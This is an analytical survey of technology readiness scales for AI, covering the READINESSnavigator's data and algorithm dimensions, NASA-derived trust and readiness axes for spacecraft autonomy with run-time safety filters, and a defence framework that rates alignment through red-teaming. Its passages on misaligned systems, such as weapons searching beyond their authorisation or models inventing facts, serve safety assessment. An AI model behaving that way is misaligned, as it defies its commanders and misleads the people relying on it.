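The READINESSnavigator is a commercial program that inventors and investors use to track a new product. Its original version has seven scales of nine levels each. Four describe the market, such as the demand for the product, and three describe the technology: intellectual property, integration with the customer's systems, and manufacturing. The manufacturing scale measures how prepared a factory is to make physical goods, so it is of little use for software. In 2019 Eljasik-Swoboda, Rathgeber and Hasenauer replaced this scale with six new dimensions in *Assessing Technology Readiness for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning based Innovations*. Eljasik-Swoboda and Rathgeber worked for ONTEC, the Viennese company that makes the program.

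The middle column below draws on the questions in ONTEC's *Navigating AI Readiness* (2019), a set of slides about the extension.

| Dimension | Levels | What the team has to establish | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 6 | What the system should do and what counts as success | Complete specification |
| Algorithm | 8 | Which method suits the task and how well it works on real data | In production for this problem |
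| Data existence | 9 | Whether training data exists or could be collected | Data exists and collection is routine |
| Data format and quality | 5 | What the data means, how good it is and whether it is biased | Data is of high quality |
| Data legality | 8 | Whether the team may use the data | A supreme court has explicitly allowed this kind of use |
| Expert knowledge | 7 | What the system needs from specialists and who will provide it | High-quality knowledge in machine-readable form |

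The scales have different lengths because some would need redundant levels to reach nine. The data existence scale is the closest to the original TRLs. It keeps NASA's steps but replaces flight hardware with the equipment for gathering data. At level 1, there is no data and nobody knows how to get any.

Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues do not cite Lawrence, but their data dimensions cover most of his Bands C and B. The main difference is that he put legality and access in one band, whereas they rate them separately. A company can therefore have a server full of pictures, at level 9 for existence, and no idea whether it may use them. For personal data, the legality scale also covers the ability to explain the system's results. (The authors write that EU law gives every citizen a right to such an explanation. The law is narrower than that and mainly concerns significant decisions that a computer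 makes on its own.)

Some of the ratings depend on others. An algorithm cannot rise above level 4 until the team has real data to test it on. At level 4 the team chooses how to measure the algorithm's performance, for example by missed defects or false alarms, and to do this it needs the success criteria from level 5 of the specification. A second paper by the same three authors, *Artificial Intelligence for Innovation Readiness Assessment* (2019), points out that the older market and technology scales have no such links. In 2019 the program could not yet represent the links between ratings, so users had to notice any contradictions themselves.

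### A strong algorithm held down by unclear rights

The program takes the lowest rating as the overall readiness of the product. For the six new dimensions, this minimum rule is:

overall readiness = min(specification, algorithm, existence, quality, legality, knowledge)

Suppose the maker of the bracket detector has trained it on photographs from a customer's factory. The detector works well on real parts and the engineers have tuned it. But the contract with the customer does not mention training, and some of the photographs show workers' faces. Nobody has asked a lawyer. To compare scales of different lengths, the company multiplies each level by nine and divides by the number of levels on that scale. (Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues adjusted their ratings by hand and give no formula, so this is only one simple way to do it.)

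| Dimension | Level | Rescaled to nine |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 6 of 6 | 9.0 |
| Algorithm | 6 of 8 | 6.8 |
| Data existence | 9 of 9 | 9.0 |
| Data format and quality | 4 of 5 | 7.2 |
| Data legality | 1 of 8 | 1.1 |
| Expert knowledge | 6 of 7 | 7.7 |

The minimum rating of 1.1 is a better guide here than the average of 6.8, which would suggest a product close to launch. No improvement to the algorithm can make up for photographs that the company does not have permission to use. If the customer refuses permission, the company will have to delete the photographs and will no longer have real data. Other ratings will then fall too, and the algorithm will drop back to level 4 at best.

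If the lawyers make progress and legality rises to 5 of 8, or 5.6 after rescaling, it is still the lowest rating. Without rescaling, the lowest number would be the 4 for data quality, and the company might spend its money on cleaning photographs when it should be negotiating with its customer. No product could score above 5 overall without rescaling, because the quality scale stops there. The paper acknowledges that the program needed to adjust for the scales' different lengths, but the tested version did not.

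### How well the minimum rule works

MLTRL also uses a minimum rule, but its ratings are comparable because every component of a system is rated on the same ten levels. The six dimensions measure different things. Rescaling them to the same length does not make their steps equal, and nobody has shown that level 5 of 8 for legality represents as much progress as level 3 of 5 for quality. *RAIL* notes that these scales "resist direct comparison" and uses each dimension to cap a project's level on one common scale, so a project with unclear data rights can reach level 4 at most.

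The problem is clearest at the top of the legality scale, which requires a supreme court ruling. Very few products will ever get one, and uncontroversial products are the least likely to. Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues say that a company need not go through all the courts before it launches. But under the minimum rule, a detector that has worked lawfully in 50 factories for years would stay below the top level because no supreme court had ruled on it.

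The rule also discards most of the assessors' findings. A company with five excellent ratings and one legal gap gets a 1, and so does a company that has only a vague idea. An investor who saw only the overall number could not tell them apart, even though the first might need a month with a lawyer and the second several years of work. The number is also a poor measure of progress because it stays the same while a team improves everything except its weakest dimension.

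Random errors in the ratings also push the minimum down. Suppose all six dimensions are truly at 7, and an assessor is equally likely to rate each one 6, 7 or 8, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets a 6, making the overall rating too low, is 1 − (2/3)⁶, or about 91%. With twelve dimensions it would be about 99%. Erring on the low side may be acceptable where a failure could injure someone, but it makes a framework with many dimensions look stricter than one with few, even if their standards are the same.

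Finally, under the rule, strength in one dimension never makes up for weakness in another. This is right for legality but often wrong for data and expert knowledge. Pictures of cracked brackets are scarce, and a company could partly replace them with rules from an experienced inspector. A program made entirely of such rules may need hardly any training data. Users can therefore switch off dimensions that do not apply. This option is sensible, but a team can also use it to remove a low rating, so readers of the result need to know which dimensions the team left out.

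Most of these faults disappear if the company reports all six ratings and names the lowest, for example "1, because of data rights". The program already displays the separate ratings in a chart. Readers can then use the minimum as a warning about where to look first, which is its best use.

### The trial on 25 ideas

Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues tried the extended program on 25 ideas for AI products. They say they cannot prove any benefit, because they had no control group and none of the ideas had been fully developed and brought to market when they wrote. For the idea closest to launch, the first assessment showed that nobody had defined exactly what the system should learn, and the team corrected this before development started. The team had also neglected the market, and the program's comparison with an ideal path gave it a list of tasks to do alongside the technical work.

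The company employed mostly engineers, and its ideas typically scored higher on technology than on data rights, patents and the market, where it would have had to pay outside specialists. Averaging would have let the high technology scores offset the low ones, so a minimum rule makes most sense for this kind of company.

The evidence is better for the original method than for the AI dimensions. The method's developers tested it on 57 start-ups and 26 high-tech products and reported that following it raised the chance of success by 30%. Companies that follow such a method may already be better organised, which could explain some of the difference.

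Almost everybody who used the program for AI projects found it useful but hard to understand without a coach. Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues therefore planned a chatbot that would read a project's files and question the team. They wanted it to ask about results, not just whether a task was done, because innovators naturally want high scores. Any team that fills in its own ratings has the same temptation to score itself highly.

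### The Use Case-Centered AI Readiness Level

A team can fill in the six dimensions in almost any order, and engineers will probably start with the algorithm. Müller, Roth and Kreimeyer (2026), in *Reframing AI readiness*, want to prevent this. They argue that many AI projects fail even though the technology is mature, because nobody has properly described the problem in the terms of the field, or because the data is poor from the start. After analysing existing readiness models, they proposed the Use Case-Centered AI Readiness Level, an eleven-level scale that links the readiness of the problem, the data and the technology from planning to implementation. The scale requires teams to frame the problem, audit the data and comply with the law before they begin the technical implementation.

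Others give similar reasons for failure. A paper from the US branch of Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, lists five main reasons, including models that optimise the wrong measure, too little suitable data, and a focus on using the latest technique rather than solving a real problem. UQ Business School's *Question the hype* describes a review by two researchers who found that most failures had nothing to do with the quality of the data science. For instance, companies had chosen problems that did not fit their strategy or had kept the data in separate departments. The researchers drew partly on blog posts and podcasts, so their review is better evidence that these failures happen than of how common they are.

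The Stuttgart group had already worked on the first of these steps. *From theory to practice* (Müller, Roth and Kreimeyer, 2025) introduced the Application Domain Card, on which a team records how people in a field currently work and what difficulties they have. For bracket inspection, the card might show that inspectors find cracks easily but spend hours writing reports, so a better detector would not address their main difficulty. *Structuring Readiness For AI Innovation* (Hehn, Roeckel and van Giffen, 2026) studied a comparable document, the Design Challenge Brief, which teams use to coordinate their work and as a gate before design and modelling begin.

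Compulsory steps have much the same effect as the minimum rule, since a project without lawful data cannot advance however good its algorithm is. But they don't require the assessor to compare a legal rating with a technical one. The maker of the bracket detector would also have learned about the gap in its contract before paying engineers to tune the model, whereas with the READINESSnavigator it might have found out only afterwards.

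An early legal check still covers only the use the team had in mind. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) argues that TRLs rate a technical product and omit conditions at the institution that will use it, such as data-sharing agreements and human oversight. It proposes assessing whether a particular institution is prepared for a particular system at a particular scope. A second factory may have different contracts and a different works council, so the company would have to repeat the legal check there even if the detector stayed the same.

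The fixed order also has drawbacks. The metal-inspection product that Lavin and colleagues describe began as a theoretical question about geometry, and the team found a use for it only later. A company that required a defined problem at the outset might never have started the work. Lawrence's malaria project also changed its purpose, from studying correlations to predicting outbreaks, and the fault in its data was discovered only after the modelling. A data audit at the start would have had to find that fault in totals whose sources the researchers were not allowed to see.

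## Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels

Spacecraft software can have good data, a clear task and a well-tested algorithm and still go unused because the people responsible for the mission will not let it make decisions. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, a 2022 paper by Kerianne Hobbs of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and nine co-authors, therefore rates such software on two nine-level scales, one for technical readiness and one for trust. The Joint Research Centre also added a second axis, but its axis measures generality. The STAR levels came out of a working group formed in 2019 by the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

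### Why passing the tests was not enough

Spacecraft have to make some decisions alone. A Mars landing, for instance, is over before a radio signal from the lander can reach Earth. Around Earth, the number of satellites is growing faster than agencies can train people to control them.

An earlier paper from the same partnership, *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy* (Jones, Stafford and colleagues, 2021), listed 11 gaps between current systems and the ones the agencies wanted by 2035. One was that operators take a long time to adopt new autonomous capabilities, or never do. Fifteen experts scored the gaps, and they most often described this one as a problem that money alone would not solve. In a related survey, respondents expected people to hand over less to a system on its first use than in later routine use, even though the survey assumed the same technical maturity in both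 cases. These were a small group's guesses about the future, but they suggest that trust in a system can lag behind its technical maturity.

Hobbs and colleagues think ordinary TRLs do not address whether software should be trusted with some of a human controller's authority, because they assume a human is in control and brings values and a sense of context. Tests help less with this decision than they do with judging hardware. Engineers can track a thruster's weight and power use as it matures, but software has to decide well in a wide and poorly defined range of situations. Engineers also cannot fully reproduce the conditions of space on the ground, and a failed test in orbit may cause a collision and a cloud of debris.

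The paper also draws on research into how people trust machines. People often assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose confidence after an error. In a study of military pilots, one thought a single mistake would probably make pilots switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues want to avoid both this loss of trust and the opposite error of relying on automation where it does not work well.

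### The readiness axis

Each readiness level has four parts. Assurance is the evidence that the software behaves correctly, and context is how closely the test setting matches the intended use. Implementation is the state of the code, and operations is how well people and software work together.

| STAR level | Assurance | Context | Implementation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some risks considered | A use identified | Mathematical idea, no code | Idea of what authority a user could delegate |
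| 2 | Performance measures and safety concerns listed | Simulation with simplified models or clean data | Research code | User concerns listed |
| 3 | Basic operation shown | Low-fidelity simulation | Early prototypes | Walk-through of the interfaces |
| 4 | A few scenarios, enough to characterise reliability, safety and ethical use | Integrated simulation, not in real time | All algorithms in prototype | Interfaces in prototype |
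| 5 | Real-time tests with highly realistic inputs | Computing and data needs established | All prototypes complete | Operators can see what the software perceives and why it decides |
| 6 | Qualification criteria met, with normal and abnormal inputs | Relevant computing hardware, in real time | Code meets flight standards | Operators follow test results live and give feedback |
| 7 | Specific use cases tested | Prototype system in the final environment or a close match | "Early prototypes" | Specialists from several fields take part, risks quantified |
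| 8 | All formal tests passed, including stress tests | Installed in the system that will use it | Development complete | Tests confirm that operators can understand and direct it |
| 9 | Successful missions in multiple programmes | Continuous monitoring | Optional safety monitor that can intervene | Interface works in normal and abnormal conditions |

The level 7 entry for implementation repeats the wording of level 3. This must be an editing mistake, since the code already meets flight standards at level 6, and an assessor would have to ignore the entry.

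Level 9 on the STAR scale is stricter than TRL 9 because it requires "multiple programs". The paper's appendix assigns TRL 9 to the navigation system that steered NASA's Perseverance rover to within five metres of its target on Mars in 2021, based on that landing. One landing would not meet the STAR requirement. AEGIS, software that lets Mars rovers choose rocks to study, has a better case for level 9. NASA first tried it in 2009 on a rover that had already finished its main mission, then put it into routine use on a second rover in 2016 and included it in the main mission of a third.

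Hobbs and colleagues built the axis by comparing TRLs with scales for algorithms, manufacturing, commercialisation, machine learning, human use and sponsors' commitment. Some of the wording at level 7, about specific use cases and a strategy for managing data, closely follows their summary of MLTRL. They did not adopt MLTRL's rule that a changed component must return to an earlier level. At STAR 9, operators monitor a system that continues to learn, but its rating stays the same. The scale for human use, Human Readiness Levels, already required tests with representative users, but it rates how well a design suits its users, not whether they would let it act.

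Neither axis records how much the software may do by itself. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025), which shares an author with the STAR paper, proposes a separate scale for that, from 0 to 5. At level 0, the only thing a satellite can do by itself is enter a safe mode when something goes wrong. At level 5, it plans and carries out whole missions with occasional oversight. A readiness rating means little without this information, because operators may trust software to propose a manoeuvre long before they trust it to fire the thrusters.

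### The trust axis

The trust readiness levels (TrRLs) record who has found the system's performance acceptable and understandable, and under what conditions. The designer judges the system first, then a tester, then the operators. The right-hand column gives the paper's hypothetical example, a satellite that docks autonomously with another.

| TrRL | Requirement | Autonomous docking |
|---|---|---|
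| 1 | Concept acceptable to the designer | Approach seems reasonable |
| 2 | Performance understandable to the designer | Simulation behaves as expected |
| 3 | Acceptable and understandable to a tester | Simulated tests acceptable |
| 4 | The same across several conditions, including ones that could cause errors | Acceptable to a tester in several task conditions |
| 5 | Acceptable and understandable to an operator in simulation | Operator accepts it on a stand-in for the spacecraft on Earth |
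| 6 | The same in a relevant environment | Operators accept it on flight hardware |
| 7 | The same in an operational environment | Accepted for planned tasks in orbit |
| 8 | The same across several conditions, including ones known to cause errors | Accepted from many starting positions and for other tasks, such as inspection |
| 9 | Universally accepted and understood by the community of operators | Operators ask for it |

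These requirements are much vaguer than the technical ones. Hobbs and colleagues set no number of operators for levels 5 to 8 and no method for finding out what they think, and they expect further research to refine the criteria. "Universally" is a strict condition at level 9, because a single dissenting operator could block it. They also cite studies, which they call limited, in which trust in automation varied with age, culture and personality.

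### A docking satellite on both axes

The docking example uses a neural network trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries many actions in simulation and receives rewards for good results. At STAR 2, it steers a single moving point under simplified equations of orbital motion, and researchers measure fuel and time. STAR 3 adds three dimensions and rotation to the simulation. STAR 4 adds the physics of contact, and operators watch and comment. At STAR 5, the network controls a stand-in on the ground, and at STAR 6 it runs on the real flight hardware.

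The satellite reaches orbit at STAR 7, but its target is still simulated, so the two cannot collide. At STAR 8, it approaches and docks with a real spacecraft. Before each phase of the approach, the satellite plans its actions and requests the operators' approval. After docking, the operators separate the two spacecraft and repeat the approach from another angle or in different light.

From STAR 3 the design also includes *run time assurance*, a filter between the network and the thrusters. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), a later paper led by Hobbs, gives the mathematics. Engineers write each safety rule as a function h(x) of the satellite's state x, such as its position and speed, so that h(x) ≥ 0 when the satellite obeys the rule. For a minimum separation, h could be the distance to the target minus the smallest distance allowed. The simpler kind of filter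 works like this:

command sent = network's command, if the predicted path keeps every h(x) ≥ 0
command sent = backup controller's command, otherwise

A more refined filter chooses the safe command u closest to the network's command u_des by minimising ‖u_des − u‖². Suppose the speed limit at 100 metres is 0.5 metres per second and the network's command would take the satellite to 0.7. The simple filter switches to the backup, while the refined one changes the command just enough to stay within the limit, so the approach can continue. With either filter, operators need to trust only the filter to enforce the rules, and it is much easier to check than the network, though it cannot protect against dangers that no rule covers.

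### High on one axis and low on the other

Hobbs and colleagues plot trust against readiness instead of merging them into one number. They call high readiness with low trust under-confidence, and high trust with low readiness over-confidence. A docking system at STAR 8 and TrRL 4 would be a case of under-confidence. It has passed its formal tests and the operators understand it, but they do not find its performance acceptable and still dock by hand, so the software saves no work.

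Over-confidence is harder to see on this chart because the trust levels include test conditions. An operator cannot accept a system in its operational environment (TrRL 7) until it has flown there, and by then it has met much of STAR 7. A system at STAR 4 exists only in simulation, so it can reach TrRL 5 at most, even if its operators trust it enough to want to launch it. The scale therefore records distrust of good systems fairly well but excessive trust in bad ones poorly, although excessive trust is the mistake that can destroy a spacecraft.

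The readiness axis also partly measures trust. At level 8, its "operations" part requires operators to understand the software, and understanding is half of what the trust axis measures. A confusing interface would therefore lower both ratings, although "Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels" calls the axes orthogonal, meaning independent.

### Whether trust belongs to the system or its users

Jones and colleagues define trust as a relation between a system and the person assessing it. Hobbs and colleagues likewise distinguish trust, which depends on both, from *trustworthiness*, which is how competent the system really is, given its authority and what could go wrong. The Air Force Research Laboratory blurs this distinction on its page about a related programme, *STARS*, when it describes autonomy as "untrustworthy to operators", which could mean that the software is unreliable or that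 people doubt it.

A TrRL depends on the operators as well as the software, so it can change when a new crew arrives even if the code stays the same. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes flight test engineers who saw the aircraft performing as it should while it taxied by itself, though the same performance could leave the test pilot impatient and ready to take over. The researchers inferred trust afterwards from tests that had another purpose, so the example illustrates the difference more than it measures it. It suggests that a trust level should be reported with the operators it applies to, much as Héder wants a TRL to be reported with its environment and date.

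Operators can also trust a system too much. The paper aims for *calibrated* trust, in which people rely on a system when it works and step in when it does not, but the scale gives credit only for acceptance. If operators approve 95% of a docking system's good plans and 90% of its dangerous ones, they trust it a great deal but catch only one dangerous plan in ten. Testing under conditions known to cause errors, as TrRL 8 requires, might expose this, but only if the assessors measured both approval rates.

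One option is to rate trustworthiness alone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) does this for robots, with levels from T0 to T5 based on evidence about a particular system, task and setting. At T0, the absence of visible harm does not count as evidence of safety. Such a scale depends less on how users feel, but it cannot show that a sound system is unused. The AI readiness framework for US defence instead calls for justified confidence, which combines trust and trustworthiness.

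### Use since 2022

Hobbs and colleagues asked readers to report any use of the levels, successful or not. No one seems to have published a rating of a real system. The closest candidate is their own laboratory's STARS programme, which built neural-network controllers for satellites, a safety filter, and a screen on which operators can rank the safety rules or switch them off. The 2025 paper leaves rating this combination on the STAR scale to further research.

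The published tests give a rough estimate of the programme's levels. The team flew drones that imitated the motion of satellites, as STAR 5 requires. It also ran the networks and most versions of the filter on processors suitable for space, where each calculation took less than two milliseconds. Researchers proved mathematically that one docking network would always dock at a safe speed from anywhere within a certain region, although such proofs still work only for small networks and simple motion. But the team had yet to run a study with experienced spacecraft operators, so trust could be no higher than TrRL 4. That would make the programme slightly under-confident, as one would expect of a laboratory project.

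### The New Lines Institute's proposal for civilian systems

In March 2026 the New Lines Institute, a think tank in Washington, recommended that the US government consider readiness levels for autonomous systems outside defence. Its report, *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), focuses on *safety-critical* uses, in which a failure could hurt people or damage the environment. The report takes up an argument by the defence analyst Mary Cummings that generative AI went from the laboratory to the market without the testing required at TRLs 4 to 6. Drones, by contrast, had 30 years of military research behind them.

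Carchidi proposes a working group rather than a set of levels. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, would convene the group several times within a month to study the Defense Department's TRLs, decide whether their structure could be carried over to commercial systems such as AI agents, and advise on whether the research deserves funding. A month is probably enough for this modest task, though not for writing and testing a scale.

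Carchidi calls the possible result "Autonomy Readiness Levels", which is also Hobbs and colleagues' name for their technical axis. *REBAR* (2026) uses the same term for scores from simulated missions that test whether a system follows an ethical framework. Carchidi cites the Defense Department's TRLs and two programmes at DARPA, the US military's research agency, as models for the civilian version. One of these programmes, *ASIMOV*, is developing benchmarks for how ethically difficult a task is and how ready a system is to perform it. Carchidi's recommendation does not include a trust axis.

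A civilian scale would need a different trust axis. Satellite operators are a small, trained group whom an agency can ask for their views, but a driverless car also puts pedestrians at risk, and they never chose to rely on it. Hobbs and colleagues mention regulators, insurers and the wider community as stakeholders, but their trust levels cover only operators.

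## AI readiness levels for defence and national security

The defence AI Readiness Level (AIRL) adds five criteria to the TRL scale and holds a system's rating down if it falls short on any of them. Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, proposed it for US military and intelligence systems. Browne is an Air Force test pilot who wrote his thesis on assessing military AI, and Bailey heads a department at the National Intelligence University. The two of them explained the criteria at more length in a companion paper of 2025, *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, which covers narrow systems such as target recognition and leaves out artificial general intelligence. (The unified AIRL, published in 2026, has the same initials but merges three other frameworks and not this one.)

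### The complaint about TRLs

Browne and colleagues interviewed defence experts, who judged the ordinary TRL scale ineffective for AI, according to the summary of their work in *RAIL*. The summary omits the number of experts and their posts, so the interviews show that some practitioners have this complaint, but not how many.

Browne and Bailey's own reasons are that a model can reach TRL 7 and still fail because of distribution shift, and that the TRL definitions leave out data quality, transparency and users' trust. A programme can therefore call an AI component ready once it has passed its integration tests. Part of this is a complaint about lenient assessors, since tests that met GAO's definition of a relevant environment would already expose a target-recognition model to fog and camouflage. But the definition does not specify how many such conditions to test.

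### Alignment and justified confidence

*Alignment* is how closely a system's goals, behaviour and outputs match its commanders' intent, the law and the rules of engagement. One of Browne and Bailey's examples is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target. It must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires, and must not look for targets outside its authorisation. They also count bias and the tendency of language models to invent facts as alignment problems.

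The main evidence would come from red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke the system into forbidden actions or recommendations. The system fails if they succeed. A panel of specialists would also examine the system's design and decision logs for signs that it is pursuing the wrong goal. Browne and Bailey concede that nobody can fully assure alignment in an open-ended environment, that "aligned enough" is partly a value judgement, and that strict constraints may make a system less effective.

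*Justified confidence* is assurance, backed by test evidence, that an AI system will do its job reliably and within acceptable risk. The evidence includes error rates under many conditions, stress tests, trials with human operators, and monitoring for drift. The term comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, which links acceptable performance to a decision to accept some level of risk.

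Browne and Bailey set no maximum error rate, because the tolerable rate depends on what the system does. A 5% error rate might be acceptable for a system that only makes recommendations but not for one that controls a lethal weapon. They would hold back a language model that invented facts in 10% of trials, and they mention tests in which letting a model look up its answers cut the rate to 0.1%. They do not say what rate between those two would be acceptable.

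They admit that unknown failures will always remain and that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties. A short calculation shows why. If a system breaks a rule in a fraction p of situations, and the tests are independent and typical of real use, then

chance of n tests without a violation = (1 − p)ⁿ

A munition that breaks its rules 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 tests without a violation. To rule out a 1% violation rate with 95% confidence, testers need 299 clean tests, and to rule out a 0.1% rate they need about 3,000. The same calculation applies to alignment, for which Browne and Bailey suggest a threshold of extensive testing without a violation. It overstates the system's reliability if the enemy does something testers didn't anticipate.

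For simple components, they suggest mathematical proof as a supplement, such as a proof that a weapon will not fire unless its classifier is more than 99% confident that the target is hostile. Such a proof would be useful, but it would cover only the firing rule, and the classifier could still be more than 99% confident that a target is hostile when it is not.

### Governance, data and people

*Governance* covers the rules and oversight around a system throughout its service life. Browne and Bailey would look for a risk plan, an independent audit, control over model versions, a legal review, and a way to switch the system off. They would also check that the contract lets the military inspect and update the model. A review board, modelled on those that clear aircraft to fly, could check all this, and every AI component could come with a safety case, a written argument that it is safe enough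 for its purpose.

Governance is the criterion that deals with change after launch. A retrained or drifting model can become unready, and under the framework a new failure in the field triggers a reassessment. Browne and Bailey concede that governance is hard to quantify and slows approval, and that a programme can have all the right procedures but treat them as a formality. They want concrete indicators instead, such as certification by an independent test organisation.

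*Data readiness* covers the quality, quantity and variety of the training data, the realism of the test data, and the supply of new data once the system is in use. It shares its name with Lawrence's scale but does not use his bands. A drone's vision model trained only on summer pictures would rate low for winter operations, so one model can have different data ratings for different missions. Assessors could measure how much of the expected range of terrain, light and enemy tactics the data covers. However, no data exists from future wars, and live-fire data is expensive. Browne and Bailey would give a system trained mostly on simulations a moderate rating and have the programme validate it on real data as soon as possible.

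*Human readiness* covers training, procedures, interface design, and whether operators trust the system to the right degree. The best evidence is an exercise in which operators use the system correctly and step in when it goes wrong. Surveys and the share of operators qualified on the system would also count. Browne and Bailey accept that judgements of human readiness can be subjective. They add that this criterion tends to lag behind the other four because people need the real system or a good simulator to train on. At a minimum, they want key staff trained and initial procedures written before anyone deploys the system.

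The criteria overlap substantially. Invented facts count against both alignment and justified confidence. A confusing interface counts against human readiness and, if the trials include operators, against justified confidence too. The overlap does no harm when the aim is to stop an unready system, but it makes the separate ratings less useful for finding out what to fix.

### From TRL 9 to AIRL 1

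In the 2024 version, as *RAIL* summarises it, a system advances on the TRL scale only if it meets minimum thresholds on all five criteria. One way to write such a rule is:

AIRL = the highest level, no higher than the TRL, whose minimum standards the system meets on all five criteria

Suppose an intelligence agency buys a commercial language-model assistant to summarise reports. The agency accepts the maker's claim of TRL 9 because thousands of companies use the assistant every day. The ratings below are invented for illustration.

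| Criterion | What the assessors find | Highest level it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Stays within its rules, but sometimes invents a source | 5 |
| Justified confidence | Good results on office documents, few tests on intelligence reports | 4 |
| Governance | No right to inspect the model, nobody assigned to monitor it | 1 |
| Data readiness | Maker does not disclose the training data | 2 |
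| Human readiness | Analysts have trained with it and passed an exercise | 6 |

The assistant is at AIRL 1 because of governance alone. If the agency negotiates inspection rights and appoints someone to monitor the outputs, the rating rises only to 2 because the training data is undisclosed. As with the READINESSnavigator's minimum rule, a manager learns more from the five entries than from the final number.

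Browne and colleagues applied their framework to several cases and found that systems with high TRLs often fell short in the AI-specific areas. *RAIL* reports its lowest result, AIRL 1, for commercially mature systems at TRL 9. Based on these cases, the paper advises programme managers to improve alignment, transparency, governance, user interfaces and data management, a list that closely matches the framework's criteria.

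In their abstract, Browne and colleagues call these systems "hypothetical". They may have based the systems on real products, but the ratings follow from how they chose to describe each one. The cases show that the framework can produce a large gap between the two scales. How often a real military system would show such a gap is still unknown.

Some of the drop from 9 to 1 may also come from a generous TRL carried over from office use, since an office is not the operational environment of an intelligence agency or a combat unit. Under NASA's guidance on new configurations, a strict assessor would have given the commercial assistant a lower TRL before considering any of the five criteria.

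The 2025 paper has no numbered levels, and its gates are less strict. Browne and Bailey would let commanders deploy a system that only partly meets a criterion if the need is urgent, provided the programme records the shortfall and plans around it. Leaders could also knowingly waive the requirement for explanations. A low score on alignment or justified confidence should stop some systems, but the paper does not specify which ones. In practice, the strictness of the gates would depend on the officer who decides whether a system passes.

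### Measuring alignment, and the cost of delay

The proposal's main weakness is that several of its criteria, especially alignment, have no agreed measure. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established safety methods with ill-defined terms and so lower the thresholds that defence systems have to meet. The paper criticises how developers evaluate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. It does not address the defence AIRL, but the same criticism applies, because a contractor could present a panel's favourable verdict on alignment instead of the failure rate a safety engineer would require.

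Browne and Bailey's partial answer is that their criteria supplement existing assessments. They expect standard alignment tests to emerge, as penetration testing did in computer security, and would rely on expert panels until then. They want an independent team to do the assessment, to limit overly optimistic ratings.

The criterion is worth keeping despite its vagueness, because an error rate measured on ordinary tasks could miss misalignment. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that misalignment can arise in training without enemy interference and may get worse as systems become more capable. It contrasts this with older reliability failures, such as the timing error that made a Patriot battery miss an incoming Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991. Engineers could trace that fault to a piece of code, but they can't yet reliably do the same for a goal that a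 neural network picked up in training.

Some of the proposed measures for the other criteria are easy to count but weak. Browne and Bailey suggest a dashboard showing the number of tests passed, the share of required data collected, and the hours of training completed. A unit can complete all its training hours and still approve every target the system proposes. They also suggest an exercise in which operators have to respond correctly. This is a much better measure, and it would be unfortunate if the dashboard replaced it.

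They accept that heavy testing slows fielding, but argue that a failure in combat would do more harm than the delay, and that simulators and automatic test suites have made broad testing cheaper. They would also fit the effort to the risk, with a light review for a logistics program and the full process for an autonomous weapon, and would allow faster reviews in wartime as long as the essential checks remained. This is reasonable, but they don't estimate how much time or money the process would take for any system. They also mention only in passing that fielding a system late does harm in combat too.

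### What official guidance required by late 2026

By late 2026 the US Department of Defense had AI-specific guidance for testing, but it does not appear to have added AI-specific criteria to its readiness levels. Its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) defines TRLs separately for hardware and software, and describes further scales for manufacturing, integration, whole systems and sustainment, but has no section on AI. The guidebook is advisory, though US law makes one step on the scale compulsory. A major weapons programme cannot pass Milestone B, the approval to begin full development, until an official certifies that its technology has worked in a relevant environment.

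The department revised the guidebook in February 2025. MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), which introduces a framework for getting new technology into military use, links to the revision and lists five areas of readiness, none of them specific to AI. The packet marks a software readiness level as "coming soon".

The department does add scales when it finds gaps in the old ones. A 2025 article in the military procurement magazine Defense Acquisition describes one such case. By the end of 2022, an office had noticed that a technology could have high technology and manufacturing readiness levels but still be impractical for troops or match no funded requirement. The office therefore created readiness levels for requirements and for the equipment's users.

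Human readiness has come closest to official adoption. In *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), the Department of Defense announced that it had officially adopted the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's version of Human Readiness Levels, the kind of scale that Hobbs and colleagues had compared with TRLs. The human readiness of any system, with or without AI, should advance in step with its TRL. Browne and Bailey's human readiness criterion also covers whether particular operators and commanders have been trained.

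Most of the AI-specific material is in the guidance on testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells government test teams how to examine data sets, models and the systems around them. It also deals with calibrated trust, contracts and the department's policies on responsible AI, so it touches on nearly everything in the defence AIRL. But it has no chapter on readiness levels, treats expert systems as ordinary software and leaves much of generative AI to later editions.

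Justified confidence is also difficult to establish through testing. According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict and can alter with small changes in the input. Developers also change the systems so quickly that the results of one test may not hold for the next version. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start and using mathematical proofs alongside physical trials. The Department of Defense's testing office describes the methods and tools as "still emerging" on its web page for this work, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. Until they mature, it would be hard for the office to set a firm pass mark for each level.

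The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier tests of autonomous systems. Neither document provides a readiness scale, but the tests they describe could produce evidence for a readiness assessment.

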